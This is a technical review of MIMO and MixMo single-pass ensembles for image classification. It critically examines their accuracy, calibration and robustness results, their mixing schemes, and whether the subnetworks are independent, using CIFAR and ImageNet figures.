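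It isn't clear why the naive multi-head network did so well. It trained for 250 epochs (passes through the training set) and the ordinary network for 200, but longer training usually makes a network more confident. Another possible cause is that the loss adds up three nearly equal terms, so the weight penalty counts for only a third as much relative to the data if its coefficient is unchanged.

MIMO's advantage over the naive multi-head network is clearer on the other measures. On CIFAR-100, the naive multi-head network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one and achieved only about a fifth of MIMO's gain in NLL. On CIFAR-10, it barely improved ECE and did not improve accuracy or NLL. The evidence that diverse subnetworks help is therefore stronger for accuracy and NLL on clean images than for the large drop in ECE on CIFAR-100.

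On ImageNet, TreeNet with two members had better accuracy and NLL than MIMO, and its ECE of 0.017 was less than half of MIMO's. Havasi and colleagues write that MIMO significantly outperforms the other single-pass methods on all three benchmarks, a comparison that excludes TreeNet because it needs 1.5 passes. That is fair if only one pass is allowed, but on these figures TreeNet is the better choice for ImageNet if 50% more computation is acceptable. On the two CIFAR datasets, MIMO was better than TreeNet on every measure in the table. TreeNet may have done better on ImageNet because its separate later layers give its members extra weights, which matter more when the base network has little spare capacity.

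BatchEnsemble's four members share most of their weights, but each needs its own forward pass. It was less well calibrated than MIMO on all three datasets, with an ECE of 0.021 on CIFAR-10, 0.056 on CIFAR-100 and 0.049 on ImageNet.

### Unequal training

TreeNet's two members also beat the deep ensemble's four full networks on clean ImageNet images, with 78.1% accuracy against 77.5% and an ECE of 0.017 against 0.031. TreeNet trained for longer, which makes this result less surprising. On ImageNet, TreeNet, the naive multi-head network and MIMO trained for 150 epochs, while the ordinary network and the members of the deep ensemble trained for 90.

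MIMO also used batch repetition, which according to the paper made its training computation comparable to that of the deep ensemble. On CIFAR it had a stronger weight penalty too (0.0003 instead of 0.0002). Some of MIMO's advantage over the ordinary network may therefore come from longer or better-tuned training. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained with the same number of epochs and the same repetition, which would have settled this.

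The nearest substitute is the naive multi-head network, which trained for as many epochs as MIMO. MIMO was still 0.9 points more accurate than this network on ImageNet, and its ECE was 0.037 rather than 0.043. This suggests that longer training doesn't explain all of the accuracy gain, and that the extra epochs could have hidden a small calibration benefit by making MIMO's subnetworks more confident than a network trained for only 90 epochs.

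### Corrupted images

Ordinary networks are worst calibrated on inputs that differ from their training data, which is also where their confidence matters most. The usual test adds artificial damage to an existing test set. The CIFAR version, as described in *Prune and Tune Ensembles* (Whitaker and Whitley, 2022), applies 20 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which turns 10,000 test images into a million.

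MIMO's ECE was clearly lower than the ordinary network's on corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.112 against 0.153) and corrupted CIFAR-100 (0.129 against 0.239). On corrupted CIFAR-100, it was also slightly lower than the deep ensemble's 0.138. Still, an ECE of 0.129 is large. If the miscalibration is mostly overconfidence, as is typical on corrupted images, MIMO's average confidence was about 67% when it was right 54% of the time.

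Havasi and colleagues attribute MIMO's robustness to averaging diverse predictions. Results from the control, a naive multi-head network with almost no diversity, make this doubtful for corrupted CIFAR-100. The ordinary network had an NLL of 2.70 there, the control 2.34 and MIMO 2.28. The control therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of MIMO's improvement in NLL, and about three quarters of its improvement in ECE. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the control matched MIMO's accuracy. Diversity explains more of the other gains, including most of the ECE gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 and most of the accuracy gain on corrupted CIFAR-100.

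On corrupted ImageNet, MIMO was more accurate than the ordinary network (43.3% against 40.5%) and had a better NLL (3.03 against 3.20), but its ECE was almost the same (0.106 against 0.105). The deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.051 despite being less accurate than MIMO, so higher accuracy doesn't explain its better calibration. Here MIMO did not reproduce the main calibration benefit of an ensemble. That may be because it had two members instead of four, or because with ρ = 0.6 those two shared many features and disagreed less. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a two-network ensemble.

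### New collections of photographs

Blur and noise are only one kind of distribution shift. The appendix of Havasi and colleagues adds tests on photographs that other researchers had collected separately. These tests cover only the ordinary ResNet-50, MIMO and wide MIMO because they required a lot of computation.

ImageNetV2 is an attempt to repeat the collection of ImageNet's validation images. On it, MIMO had higher accuracy than the ordinary network (65.7% against 64.4%) and lower NLL (1.51 against 1.58), but worse ECE (0.084 against 0.074). If both networks were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 74.1% for MIMO and 71.8% for the ordinary network, a larger difference than in accuracy. The set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is about half a point, and a one-point rise in ECE is suggestive but not conclusive.

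ImageNet-A is a much harder set, made up of natural photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. The ordinary network classified 0.7% of them correctly and MIMO 1.4%. NLL improved from 8.09 to 7.76, but a model that gave each of the 1,000 classes the same probability would have done better, at 6.91. MIMO was no better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.432 against the ordinary network's 0.425. Because almost every answer was wrong, ECE here is close to the average confidence, so both networks were more than 40% confident on average.

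MIMO also scored higher on ObjectNet (28.1% against 25.9%), which shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered surroundings, and on two tests of stability across video frames (31.8% against 29.9%, and 22.2% against 21.7%). These three tests have no calibration figures.

Havasi and colleagues conclude that MIMO "consistently outperforms" other methods across distribution shifts, which is right for accuracy and NLL. But the appendix also gives ECE for four image sets (ImageNet, its corrupted version, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A). On all four, standard MIMO had a higher ECE than the ordinary network, and wide MIMO's was higher still. The increases for standard MIMO were small, between 0.003 and 0.010, but the results do not support the idea that MIMO improves calibration at ImageNet scale.

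Later work confirms that the kind of shift tested matters. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a different hospital scanner or a new geographic location. Ensembling improved calibration on both shifted and unshifted data, whichever other calibration method they combined it with. One would therefore expect an ensemble to improve on ImageNetV2 too. The lack of improvement there may be because two subnetworks in a ResNet-50 behave too little like separate models.

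### The missing temperature

None of these comparisons uses temperature scaling. Havasi and colleagues mention it as one of several simple methods that are "orthogonal" to MIMO, meaning that combining it with MIMO could bring a further gain. But it could also be applied to the ordinary network, so the important comparison is between MIMO and the ordinary network when both use it.

On CIFAR-100, MIMO lowered ECE by 0.064, while temperature scaling lowered it by more than twice as much in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. Their network was different and worse calibrated, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, but their result shows that temperature scaling, which takes less compute, can produce a reduction as large as MIMO's. Temperature scaling could also provide part of the gain in NLL, but not the gain in accuracy.

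A temperature that is right for clean images can be wrong for damaged ones. Roschewitz and colleagues found that for ensembles under shift, calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. Rahaman and Thiery recommend the opposite for ordinary test data, but the two findings are compatible, because averaging calibrated members produces underconfidence, which gives some protection against overconfidence on unfamiliar images. Roschewitz and colleagues also report that improving calibration under shift often worsens calibration on unshifted data.

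### Later figures from the shared code

Havasi and colleagues built their benchmarks on Uncertainty Baselines, a public collection of code from Google and several universities. The paper on that collection, *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), lists MIMO among the methods available for CIFAR and ImageNet but gives no new accuracy or calibration figures for it. Nado and colleagues left the eight methods in their ImageNet chart unnamed to discourage comparisons, and referred readers to leaderboards in the code repository instead.

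In October 2021, Nado and Tran wrote in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* that Google had fully released tuning results and trained models only for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The collection's methods for that task did not include MIMO.

The shared code also means that matching numbers in different papers are not always separate measurements. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same NLL and ECE for dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as Havasi and colleagues do, so at least that baseline was probably a reference result rather than a new run. The CIFAR-100 accuracies differ, at 77.6% and 79.6%, which looks like a misprint in one of the papers. *Ex uno plures* reports an ECE for MIMO of 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.022 on CIFAR-100 with the Wide ResNet, but marks both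 as taken from Havasi and colleagues.

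## How does the way inputs are mixed change the result?

A MIMO network adds its encoded images together in the first layer. Ramé and colleagues treat addition as one of many ways to combine the images. Their method, MixMo, changes only this step and keeps the separate encoders, the shared layers and the separate outputs. They took the alternatives from data augmentation, where researchers had been mixing training images for several years to make ordinary networks more accurate.

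### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup blends two images and their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two random training images and a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and train the network on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

With λ = 0.7, Mixup blends a dog image and a truck image into a double exposure with the label "70% dog, 30% truck". λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform for α = 1 and concentrates around 0.5 as α grows. Training on these blends is meant to make predictions change steadily between training examples. On CIFAR-100, Mixup cut the error of a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 19.4% to 17.5%.

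CutMix pastes instead of blending. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, replace a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle of another:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathbf{M} \odot x_1 + (1-\mathbf{M}) \odot x_2$$

The mask **M** is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The label is the same weighted average as in Mixup, but λ is now the share of the area that still shows the first image. For λ = 0.75, the patch has half the height and half the width of the image. The network has to recognise each object from a partial view, which should teach it to use more than the object's most distinctive part. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an error of 23.7% without mixing, 22.6% with Mixup and 21.4% with CutMix.

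### MixMo's two mixing blocks

Let $l_1 = W_1 * x_1$ and $l_2 = W_2 * x_2$ be the two encoded images. MIMO passes on $l_1 + l_2$. Linear-MixMo, the counterpart of Mixup, passes on

$$2\left[\kappa\, l_1 + (1-\kappa)\, l_2\right]$$

with a new random ratio κ for each pair, drawn from Beta(2, 2). At κ = 0.5 this is exactly MIMO's sum. Cut-MixMo, the counterpart of CutMix, passes on

$$2\left[\mathbf{M} \odot l_1 + (1-\mathbf{M}) \odot l_2\right]$$

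where the mask selects the first image on a share κ of the area. Half the time the first image fills the rectangle, and half the time it fills everything outside. Each position therefore belongs to each image equally often, and the factor of 2 makes the average over all masks equal to MIMO's sum.

Cut-MixMo trains each output to predict the label of its own image, however little of that image is visible, whereas ordinary CutMix trains a single output on a mixed label.

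MixMo mixes features instead of pixels because each image has to pass through its own encoder before the images are combined. Mixing features has no advantage in itself, since Yun and colleagues found that in ordinary networks it gave a slightly higher ImageNet error than mixing pixels (21.8% against 21.4%). *Enhanced Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Ensemble Models* (2024) later used the same design, with two encoders, a patch mask and two output layers, for networks that have to learn new classes from a few examples each.

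### Weighting the two losses

If one image fills only a ninth of the area, its label is much harder to predict than the other one. MixMo therefore weights the two losses unequally:

$$L = w_r(\kappa)\,L_1 + w_r(1-\kappa)\,L_2, \qquad w_r(\kappa) = \frac{2\,\kappa^{1/r}}{\kappa^{1/r} + (1-\kappa)^{1/r}}$$

Ramé and colleagues use r = 3. For κ = 1/9, the areas are in the ratio 1:8, so their cube roots are in the ratio 1:2, and the weights are 0.67 for the small image and 1.33 for the large one. Setting r = 1 would make the weights proportional to area, at 0.22 and 1.78, and a very large r would bring both close to 1.

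In their tests on CIFAR-100, r = 1 made the subnetworks more diverse but less accurate, and high values of r strongly reduced diversity. Values from 3 to 6 worked well. The best value depends on the rest of the design. Sun and colleagues returned to weights proportional to area for a variant whose subnetworks share most of their features, reasoning that these features get enough training signal whichever image dominates.

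### Training on patches, testing on sums

At test time, MixMo uses the plain sum $l_1 + l_2$, as MIMO does, because a mask would discard part of each encoding. But training only on patch-mixed encodings would never expose the network to such a sum.

Training therefore uses both kinds of mixing. Each batch receives patch mixing with probability p = 0.5 and linear mixing otherwise. Over the last twelfth of training (epochs 275 to 300 on CIFAR), p falls steadily to zero. The linear mixing keeps its random ratio until the end, so it only approximates the test-time sum. According to Ramé and colleagues, this final phase slightly raises the accuracy of the individual subnetworks.

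### Do patches make the subnetworks stronger and more diverse?

Blending two images makes an ordinary network's task harder because each image obscures the other. In a MIMO network, the encoders place the images in largely separate channels, so blending mostly scales each image's features up or down. Patch mixing uses a mask to remove some features altogether. The mask acts right after the first layer, where each position depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, so later layers can't recover what it hides. Ramé and colleagues expect this to strengthen each subnetwork as CutMix strengthens an ordinary network.

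They also expect more diversity, because the two subnetworks receive complementary regions and so can't rely on the same region. This argument is weaker, because the masks are random. Over hundreds of epochs both subnetworks receive every region equally often, so the masks create no lasting pressure for either to specialise.

Diversity here is the number of test images that exactly one subnetwork gets wrong, divided by the number that both get wrong. On CIFAR-100 it was about 0.76 for a deep ensemble of two networks, 0.77 for MIMO, 0.78 for Linear-MixMo and 0.85 for Cut-MixMo. Raising p above 0.6 increased diversity further but made the individual subnetworks less accurate, and the ensemble was best with p between 0.5 and 0.6.

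The higher ratio does not mean that the subnetworks correct each other more often. The average subnetwork was 79.8% accurate in MIMO and 82.3% accurate in Cut-MixMo. Together with the ratios, these accuracies imply the following approximate shares of test images:

| | Exactly one subnetwork wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIMO | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| Cut-MixMo | 10.6% | 12.4% |

The ratio rose because errors made by both subnetworks fell faster than errors made by only one. Averaging the two predictions added about 2.6 points of accuracy in MIMO and 2.1 in Cut-MixMo. Cut-MixMo is therefore more accurate because its individual subnetworks are better, not because it gains more from averaging.

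The shape of the mask matters less than whether there is one. These results are for CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet-28-10 and a batch repetition of b = 2:

| How the two encoded images share the area | Accuracy | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear blend | 82.5% | 0.676 |
| Left and right parts | 82.8% | 0.627 |
| Top and bottom parts | 84.0% | 0.573 |
| One large irregular region (FMix) | 83.8% | 0.602 |
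| Scattered blocks (PatchUp) | 84.2% | 0.581 |
| Spots like a cow's (CowMask) | 84.2% | 0.561 |
| Rectangle (CutMix) | 84.4% | 0.563 |

Every mask did better than the linear blend, although splitting the area into left and right parts barely raised accuracy. Ramé and colleagues don't explain why. Many objects may look similar on both sides, so hiding one side would remove little information.

Another ablation varies the number of encoders and output layers. With one of each, the method augments the training of an ordinary network by mixing features after the first layer and mixing the labels to match.

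| Encoders | Output layers | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.666 |
| 1 | 2 (one for the larger image, one for the smaller) | 0.598 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.563 |

The full design is the best of the four, and adding a second encoder without a second output layer makes the results worse. But the version with one encoder and one output layer, which isn't an ensemble, has a much lower NLL than MIMO, which scored 0.688 at the same batch repetition. That version achieves about two thirds of Cut-MixMo's improvement over MIMO.

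### Separating augmentation from ensembling

The main comparison on CIFAR-100 uses the same Wide ResNet-28-10, with b = 4 for the multi-input networks. These networks all have M = 2 subnetworks, whereas the original MIMO network for this dataset had three. Training compute is given relative to one ordinary network.

| Network | Training cost | Passes | Accuracy | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
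| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 81.63% | 0.739 |
| Ordinary, with Mixup | 1 | 1 | 83.44% | 0.657 |
| Ordinary, with CutMix | 1 | 1 | 84.05% | 0.648 |
| Two networks | 2 | 2 | 83.17% | 0.664 |
| Two networks, with CutMix | 2 | 2 | 85.74% | 0.571 |
| MIMO | 4 | 1 | 83.06% | 0.661 |
| Linear-MixMo | 4 | 1 | 83.08% | 0.656 |
| Linear-MixMo, with CutMix | 4 | 1 | 85.47% | 0.558 |
| Cut-MixMo | 4 | 1 | 85.40% | 0.535 |
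| Cut-MixMo, with CutMix | 4 | 1 | 85.77% | 0.524 |

For the ordinary network, augmentation and ensembling contribute almost independently. CutMix lowers NLL by 0.091, a second network lowers it by 0.075, and the two together lower it by 0.168, close to the sum. The accuracy gains are 2.4, 1.5 and 4.1 points, respectively.

Cut-MixMo includes patch mixing, so comparing it with two networks trained without mixing counts the benefit of augmentation as a benefit of ensembling. A single CutMix network is a fairer baseline. Adding a second CutMix network to it raises accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers NLL by 0.077. Compared with the same baseline, Cut-MixMo provides about four fifths of that accuracy gain (1.35 points) and lowers NLL more (by 0.113).

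MixMo can be combined with CutMix. Each input is then an image with a patch of another pasted in, so one training example can contain up to four photographs. Without CutMix, Cut-MixMo is 2.3 points more accurate than Linear-MixMo and its NLL is 0.121 lower. With CutMix, these gaps shrink to 0.3 points and 0.034. Pasting patches into the pixels therefore gives most of the benefit of pasting them into the features, but not all of the NLL gain.

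The MixMo abstract states that its models "notably outperform data augmented deep ensembles", which on CIFAR-100 holds for NLL but not for accuracy. MixMo's NLL was 0.524 against 0.571 for the ensembles, with a variation of 0.005. The best accuracies were effectively tied at 85.77% and 85.74%, since the MixMo result varied by 0.14 points between runs. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10, where Cut-MixMo without extra augmentation and two CutMix networks both reached 97.5% accuracy, with NLLs of 0.081 and 0.086 respectively.

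With b = 2, Cut-MixMo with CutMix takes about as much compute to train as two networks, and it reached 85.18% accuracy and an NLL of 0.545. With equal training compute, the two separate networks are more accurate, but Cut-MixMo has the lower NLL and needs only one pass per prediction.

The comparison also lacks a single CutMix network trained with batch repetition, which would show how much of the gain comes from longer training. A related result suggests the effect could be noticeable. Ramé and colleagues report 83.44% accuracy for their own Mixup network, and they quote 84.30% from earlier work for an ordinary network trained with Mixup and repeated images, using about seven times the usual computation.

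All the NLL figures above are measured after temperature scaling, which matters because CutMix and Mixup soften the labels and so tend to lower confidence, as averaging does. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that the two effects together cause underconfidence, so combining ensembles with data augmentation improved accuracy but worsened calibration. They also proposed a correction that avoids this trade-off. Ramé and colleagues report that the combination improved calibration in their own experiments, though they left ECE out of the main paper because they consider it unreliable.

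Recent work on augmentation still finds a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. *TreemapMix* (2026) compares 16 augmentation settings on CIFAR-100 with four vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Its method of mixing several images had the lowest ECE on all four networks (1.6% to 1.9%) with one training loss, and the highest accuracy on three of them with another.

### Choosing the epoch by test accuracy

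The main tables report each network at the epoch with the best test accuracy. This makes every result slightly too good, because picking the best epoch also picks favorable chance fluctuations on the test set. Ramé and colleagues followed earlier augmentation papers, including *CutMix*, in this practice and applied it to every method they trained. They had no validation set, so their sweeps over p, r and the shape of the mask presumably used the same test images. The temperatures are less of a concern, because the researchers fitted the temperature for each half of the test set on the other half.

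An appendix gives the CIFAR results at the end of training instead:

| Network (CIFAR-100) | Best epoch | Last epoch | Calibrated NLL, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.63% | 81.47% | 0.736 |
| Ordinary, with CutMix | 84.05% | 83.74% | 0.654 |
| Two networks, with CutMix | 85.74% | 85.46% | 0.574 |
| MIMO | 83.06% | 82.74% | 0.670 |
| Linear-MixMo, with CutMix | 85.47% | 85.24% | 0.563 |
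| Cut-MixMo | 85.40% | 85.32% | 0.536 |
| Cut-MixMo, with CutMix | 85.77% | 85.59% | 0.532 |

The accuracies drop by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the large differences remain. The ranking changes slightly, although the paper says it is exactly the same. For example, Linear-MixMo with CutMix is ahead of plain Cut-MixMo at the best epoch and behind it at the last. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the main tables therefore mean little.

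The trained networks are public, so the results are easy to check. *Welcome to MixMo's documentation!*, the code documentation by Ramé, Sun and Cord, lists CIFAR-100 accuracies within 0.2 points of the averages in the paper, including 82.92% for MIMO and 85.52% to 85.59% for Cut-MixMo, but these figures aren't a replication by another group.

### Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet

Ramé and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet at several widths on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. At normal width, Cut-MixMo with b = 4 was less accurate than a single CutMix network (64.4% against 65.1%), though its calibrated NLL was better (1.48 against 1.58).

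With three times as many channels per layer, Cut-MixMo did better on both measures, with 70.2% and 1.19 against 69.0% and 1.29. It also did slightly better than four separate networks of that width, which reached 69.7% and 1.26. However, those four networks were trained without CutMix, so this comparison again can't separate the effect of augmentation from that of ensembling.

The ImageNet runs are preliminary and cover only very wide versions of a ResNet-18. With five times the usual number of channels, the results were:

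| Network | Accuracy | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 1.121 |
| Ordinary, with CutMix | 77.4% | 1.263 |
| Cut-MixMo | 78.2% | 0.867 |

With seven times as many channels, Cut-MixMo reached 78.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.846. Its NLL was far better than that of the other two networks, partly because they did badly. Havasi and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network here, yet had an NLL of 0.943 even without temperature scaling. CutMix also made NLL worse here, whereas it helped on CIFAR. The comparison includes neither MIMO nor a deep ensemble, so we can't tell whether the gain comes from the patches or from having two subnetworks.

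### Corrupted images

Ramé and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-100 networks on corrupted images, with and without AugMix. AugMix applies several random chains of operations, such as rotation and shearing, to each training image and blends the results. They left out the AugMix operations that overlap with the test corruptions. NLL here is computed without temperature scaling.

| Network | Accuracy | NLL | Accuracy with AugMix | NLL with AugMix |
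|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.2% | 2.50 | 67.8% | 1.38 |
| Ordinary, with CutMix | 51.9% | 2.13 | – | – |
| Ordinary, with Puzzle-Mix | 58.1% | 1.96 | 70.5% | 1.34 |
| Two networks | 53.8% | 2.27 | 69.9% | 1.24 |
| MIMO | 53.6% | 2.66 | – | – |
| Linear-MixMo | 55.6% | 2.33 | 70.4% | 1.22 |
| Cut-MixMo | 57.0% | 2.04 | 71.1% | 1.16 |

CutMix did not improve the ordinary network's accuracy on these corrupted images, but Cut-MixMo was 4.8 points more accurate than that network. Pixel-level augmentation therefore doesn't explain Cut-MixMo's gain here, though it explains much of the gain on clean images. Linear-MixMo was 2 points more accurate than MIMO, although the two were equal on clean images. Varying the strength of each image's features may prepare a network for corruptions that change brightness or contrast.

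MIMO's NLL was worse than the ordinary network's (2.66 against 2.50), whereas Havasi and colleagues found a clear improvement (2.28 against 2.70). Their network had three subnetworks instead of two and trained for 250 epochs instead of 300, and either difference could matter. The difference in results suggests that MIMO's benefit under corruption depends on training details.

Without AugMix, Puzzle-Mix has the best results. It is a relative of CutMix that selects the regions to paste by how informative they are. It needs only one ordinary network, but its figures come from its own paper, not a rerun. With AugMix, Cut-MixMo is the best on both measures, but most of the improvement comes from AugMix, which raises the ordinary network's accuracy by 15.6 points. Replacing that network with Cut-MixMo adds another 3.3 points.

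## Do the subnetworks really work independently inside the shared network?

MIMO and MixMo depend on training to divide one base network into subnetworks that behave like separately trained networks. Researchers have checked whether this happens by comparing the subnetworks' weights and predictions, and by tracing which parts of the network respond to each image.

### Different weights and different predictions

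Havasi and colleagues began with a small network of three convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with M = 3. They moved in straight lines between the weights of its subnetworks,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2$$

and measured test accuracy along the way. The hidden layers are common to all subnetworks, so θ₁ and θ₂ contain only the weights of an encoder and an output layer. Each of the three subnetworks lay in its own region of high accuracy, as separately trained networks do. In a naive multi-head network, the three output layers lay in a single region, as one would expect if training moves them all towards the same minimum.

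Separate regions don't guarantee different predictions, because reordering a network's channels changes its weights without changing what it computes. A more direct measure is disagreement, the share of test images for which two members predict different classes. Havasi and colleagues measured it on the Wide ResNet-28-10, along with the KL divergence,

$$\sum_k p_1(k)\,\ln\frac{p_1(k)}{p_2(k)}$$

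which also registers differences in probability. Two members that give the classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) agree on the class but have a divergence of 0.23.

The members of the naive multi-head network were almost identical. The members of TreeNet and BatchEnsemble were more diverse, although *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found almost no disagreement between BatchEnsemble's members on handwritten digits. MIMO's members differed from each other as much as separately trained networks do. Ramé and colleagues similarly found that MIMO's error ratio on CIFAR-100 was almost the same as that of two separate networks.

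In this literature, subnetworks count as independent if they differ as much as separately trained networks do, even though the errors of separately trained networks overlap heavily. In the MIMO network of Ramé and colleagues, the average subnetwork misclassified 20.2% of the test images. If the two subnetworks' errors had been statistically independent, both would have failed on 0.202² = 4.1% of the images. The subnetworks' error ratio implies that both failed on about 14.6%, presumably because some images are hard for any network of this kind.

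### Tracing each image through the network

To find out whether the subnetworks use different channels, Havasi and colleagues measured how strongly each unit responds to each input. Let $a(x_1, x_2)$ be the value of one unit before its nonlinearity. Its conditional variance with respect to the first image is

$$V_1(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x_2}\left[\text{Var}_{x_1}\big(a(x_1, x_2)\big)\right]$$

To estimate it, one holds the second image fixed, computes the unit's variance over many different first images, and averages the result over many second images. $V_2$ is the same quantity with the roles of the two images swapped.

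For a toy case, reduce each image to a single number, 1 if it shows fur and 0 if it doesn't, each half the time. This number has a variance of 0.25, and four possible units have these conditional variances:

| Unit | $V_1$ | $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $2x_1 + 0.2x_2$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| $2x_1 + 2x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2x_1x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The unit $2x_1$ belongs entirely to the first subnetwork, and $2x_1 + 0.2x_2$ belongs almost entirely to it. The other two units serve both subnetworks. The unit $2x_1x_2$ is active only when both images show fur, so its variance with respect to the first image is 1 when the second image shows fur and 0 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.5.

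Havasi and colleagues counted 8,190 such units in the Wide ResNet-28-10. With M = 2 on CIFAR-10, each responded to one image and hardly at all to the other. With M = 3, almost all responded to just one of the three images.

Sun and colleagues found the same separation on CIFAR-100 in a much narrower network, a Wide ResNet-28-2. They kept one input fixed, varied the other, and found the channels clearly divided after each of the network's three main blocks.

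The weights at both ends of the network are consistent with this. Ramé and colleagues computed the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) of each of the 16 filters in the two encoders of a MixMo network. Each filter had a norm far from zero in only one encoder. Sun and colleagues computed the same norm for each feature in the two output layers, then divided the smaller norm by the larger to get the feature's sharing rate. For example, norms of 7 and 0.35 give a sharing rate of 5%. The average rate for MixMo was 4.9% at width 2 and 8.2% at width 5, so the narrow network separated its subnetworks at least as strictly as the wider one, although it had less capacity.

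Ramé and colleagues also used filter norms to estimate how much of a network is in use. They count a filter as active if its norm is at least 40% of the largest norm in its layer. On CIFAR-100 the active shares were:

| Width | Ordinary | Ordinary, with CutMix | Cut-MixMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 90.7% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 81.3% | 96.8% |
| 14 | 61.6% | 70.3% | 93.1% |

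Ordinary networks leave more of their filters nearly idle as they get wider, and Cut-MixMo puts most of these to use. The size of the effect depends on the threshold for counting a filter as idle. At width 10, the gap between the ordinary network and Cut-MixMo is 25 points with a 40% threshold but 11 points with a 20% threshold. CutMix alone accounts for about two fifths of the 25-point gap, so the figures don't isolate the effect of having two subnetworks.

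These measurements complicate a common way of classifying MIMO. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* groups it with ensembles whose members share every layer except the last, and raises the question of how diverse members can be when they all use the same features. MIMO's members share the hidden layers, but they share very few features when their training images are independent.

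### The same image at every input

The variance measurements use different images at the inputs, whereas at test time all inputs receive the same image. The second image's measured influence on the first subnetwork is close to zero but not exactly zero, so replacing that image could still change the first prediction, and the separation may not fully carry over to test time.

In the earlier example of the unit $2x_1 + 0.2x_2$, the second image's small contribution is random noise to the first output layer if the images are independent. If both inputs are the same image, the unit equals $2.2x_1$, so the second input's contribution always reinforces the first's. Small contributions of this kind in many units could make the members' predictions more alike or change their confidence.

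An average over independent pairs also contains almost no information about identical pairs. Suppose a unit adds 10 to its value only when both images are the same. With 50,000 training images, this adds only about 100/50,000 = 0.002 to $V_2$, yet the unit would be active on every test image. The variance test would miss such a unit, although training is unlikely to produce one because identical pairs are too rare to affect the loss much.

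The diversity figures don't have this weakness, because both groups computed them with the same test image at every input. They show that the members still differ when the network is used in practice. For accuracy, there is also an experiment by Guo, Mao and colleagues, in which Aggregated Learning, MIMO's predecessor, did about as well with unrelated images in the stack as with copies.

The corresponding test for calibration would compare each output's confidence when a test image is paired with itself and when it is paired with random other images. The papers on MIMO and MixMo don't report this comparison, so it remains possible that identical inputs shift the members' confidence.

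### Separate channels use up capacity quickly

With separate channels, M subnetworks can use only 1/M² of a layer's weights each and 1/M in total. A typical layer near the end of a Wide ResNet-28-10 connects 640 channels to 640 others with 3-by-3 filters:

| M | Channels per subnetwork | Weights per subnetwork | Weights in use overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 3,686,400 | 3,686,400 (100%) |
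| 2 | 320 | 921,600 (25%) | 1,843,200 (50%) |
| 4 | 160 | 230,400 (6.25%) | 921,600 (25%) |

This argument makes a prediction that one can check. With M = 2, each subnetwork in a network of width 10 has the shape of an ordinary network of width 5, so it should be about as accurate. With M = 3, the equivalent width is 3.3. Ramé and colleagues trained single networks at widths 3, 4 and 5 on CIFAR-100, which allows the following comparison of their accuracies:

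| | Subnetwork, M = 2 | Single network, width 5 | Subnetwork, M = 3 | Single networks, widths 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO and ordinary networks | 79.8% | 79.75% | 77.7% | 77.95%, 78.84% |
| Cut-MixMo and CutMix networks | 82.3% | 82.55% | 79.5% | 80.70%, 81.55% |

With M = 2 the prediction is accurate to within 0.3 points. With predictions averaged, MIMO with b = 2 reached 82.40% and a calibrated NLL of 0.688, close to the 82.18% and 0.693 of two separate ordinary networks of width 5. The training procedures differed, so such a close match is partly luck, but it is strong evidence that a MIMO network with M = 2 works like two half-width networks side by side.

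With M = 3, Cut-MixMo's subnetworks are more than a point worse than expected for their width. The mixing may be the cause, because with three images Cut-MixMo blends two of them linearly and then pastes in a patch of the third.

The quadratic loss of weights comes from using a single pass, in which the features of all the subnetworks have to fit into the channels at the same time. *Ex uno plures* runs a separate forward pass for each subnetwork, so each one can use all the channels in turn. It gives each subnetwork its own non-overlapping set of individual weights. Ten subnetworks can then have 10% of the weights each, instead of the 1% they would have with separate channels. In a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, ten subnetworks of this kind performed very well as an ensemble, whereas three were already too many for MIMO.

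### How many subnetworks fit?

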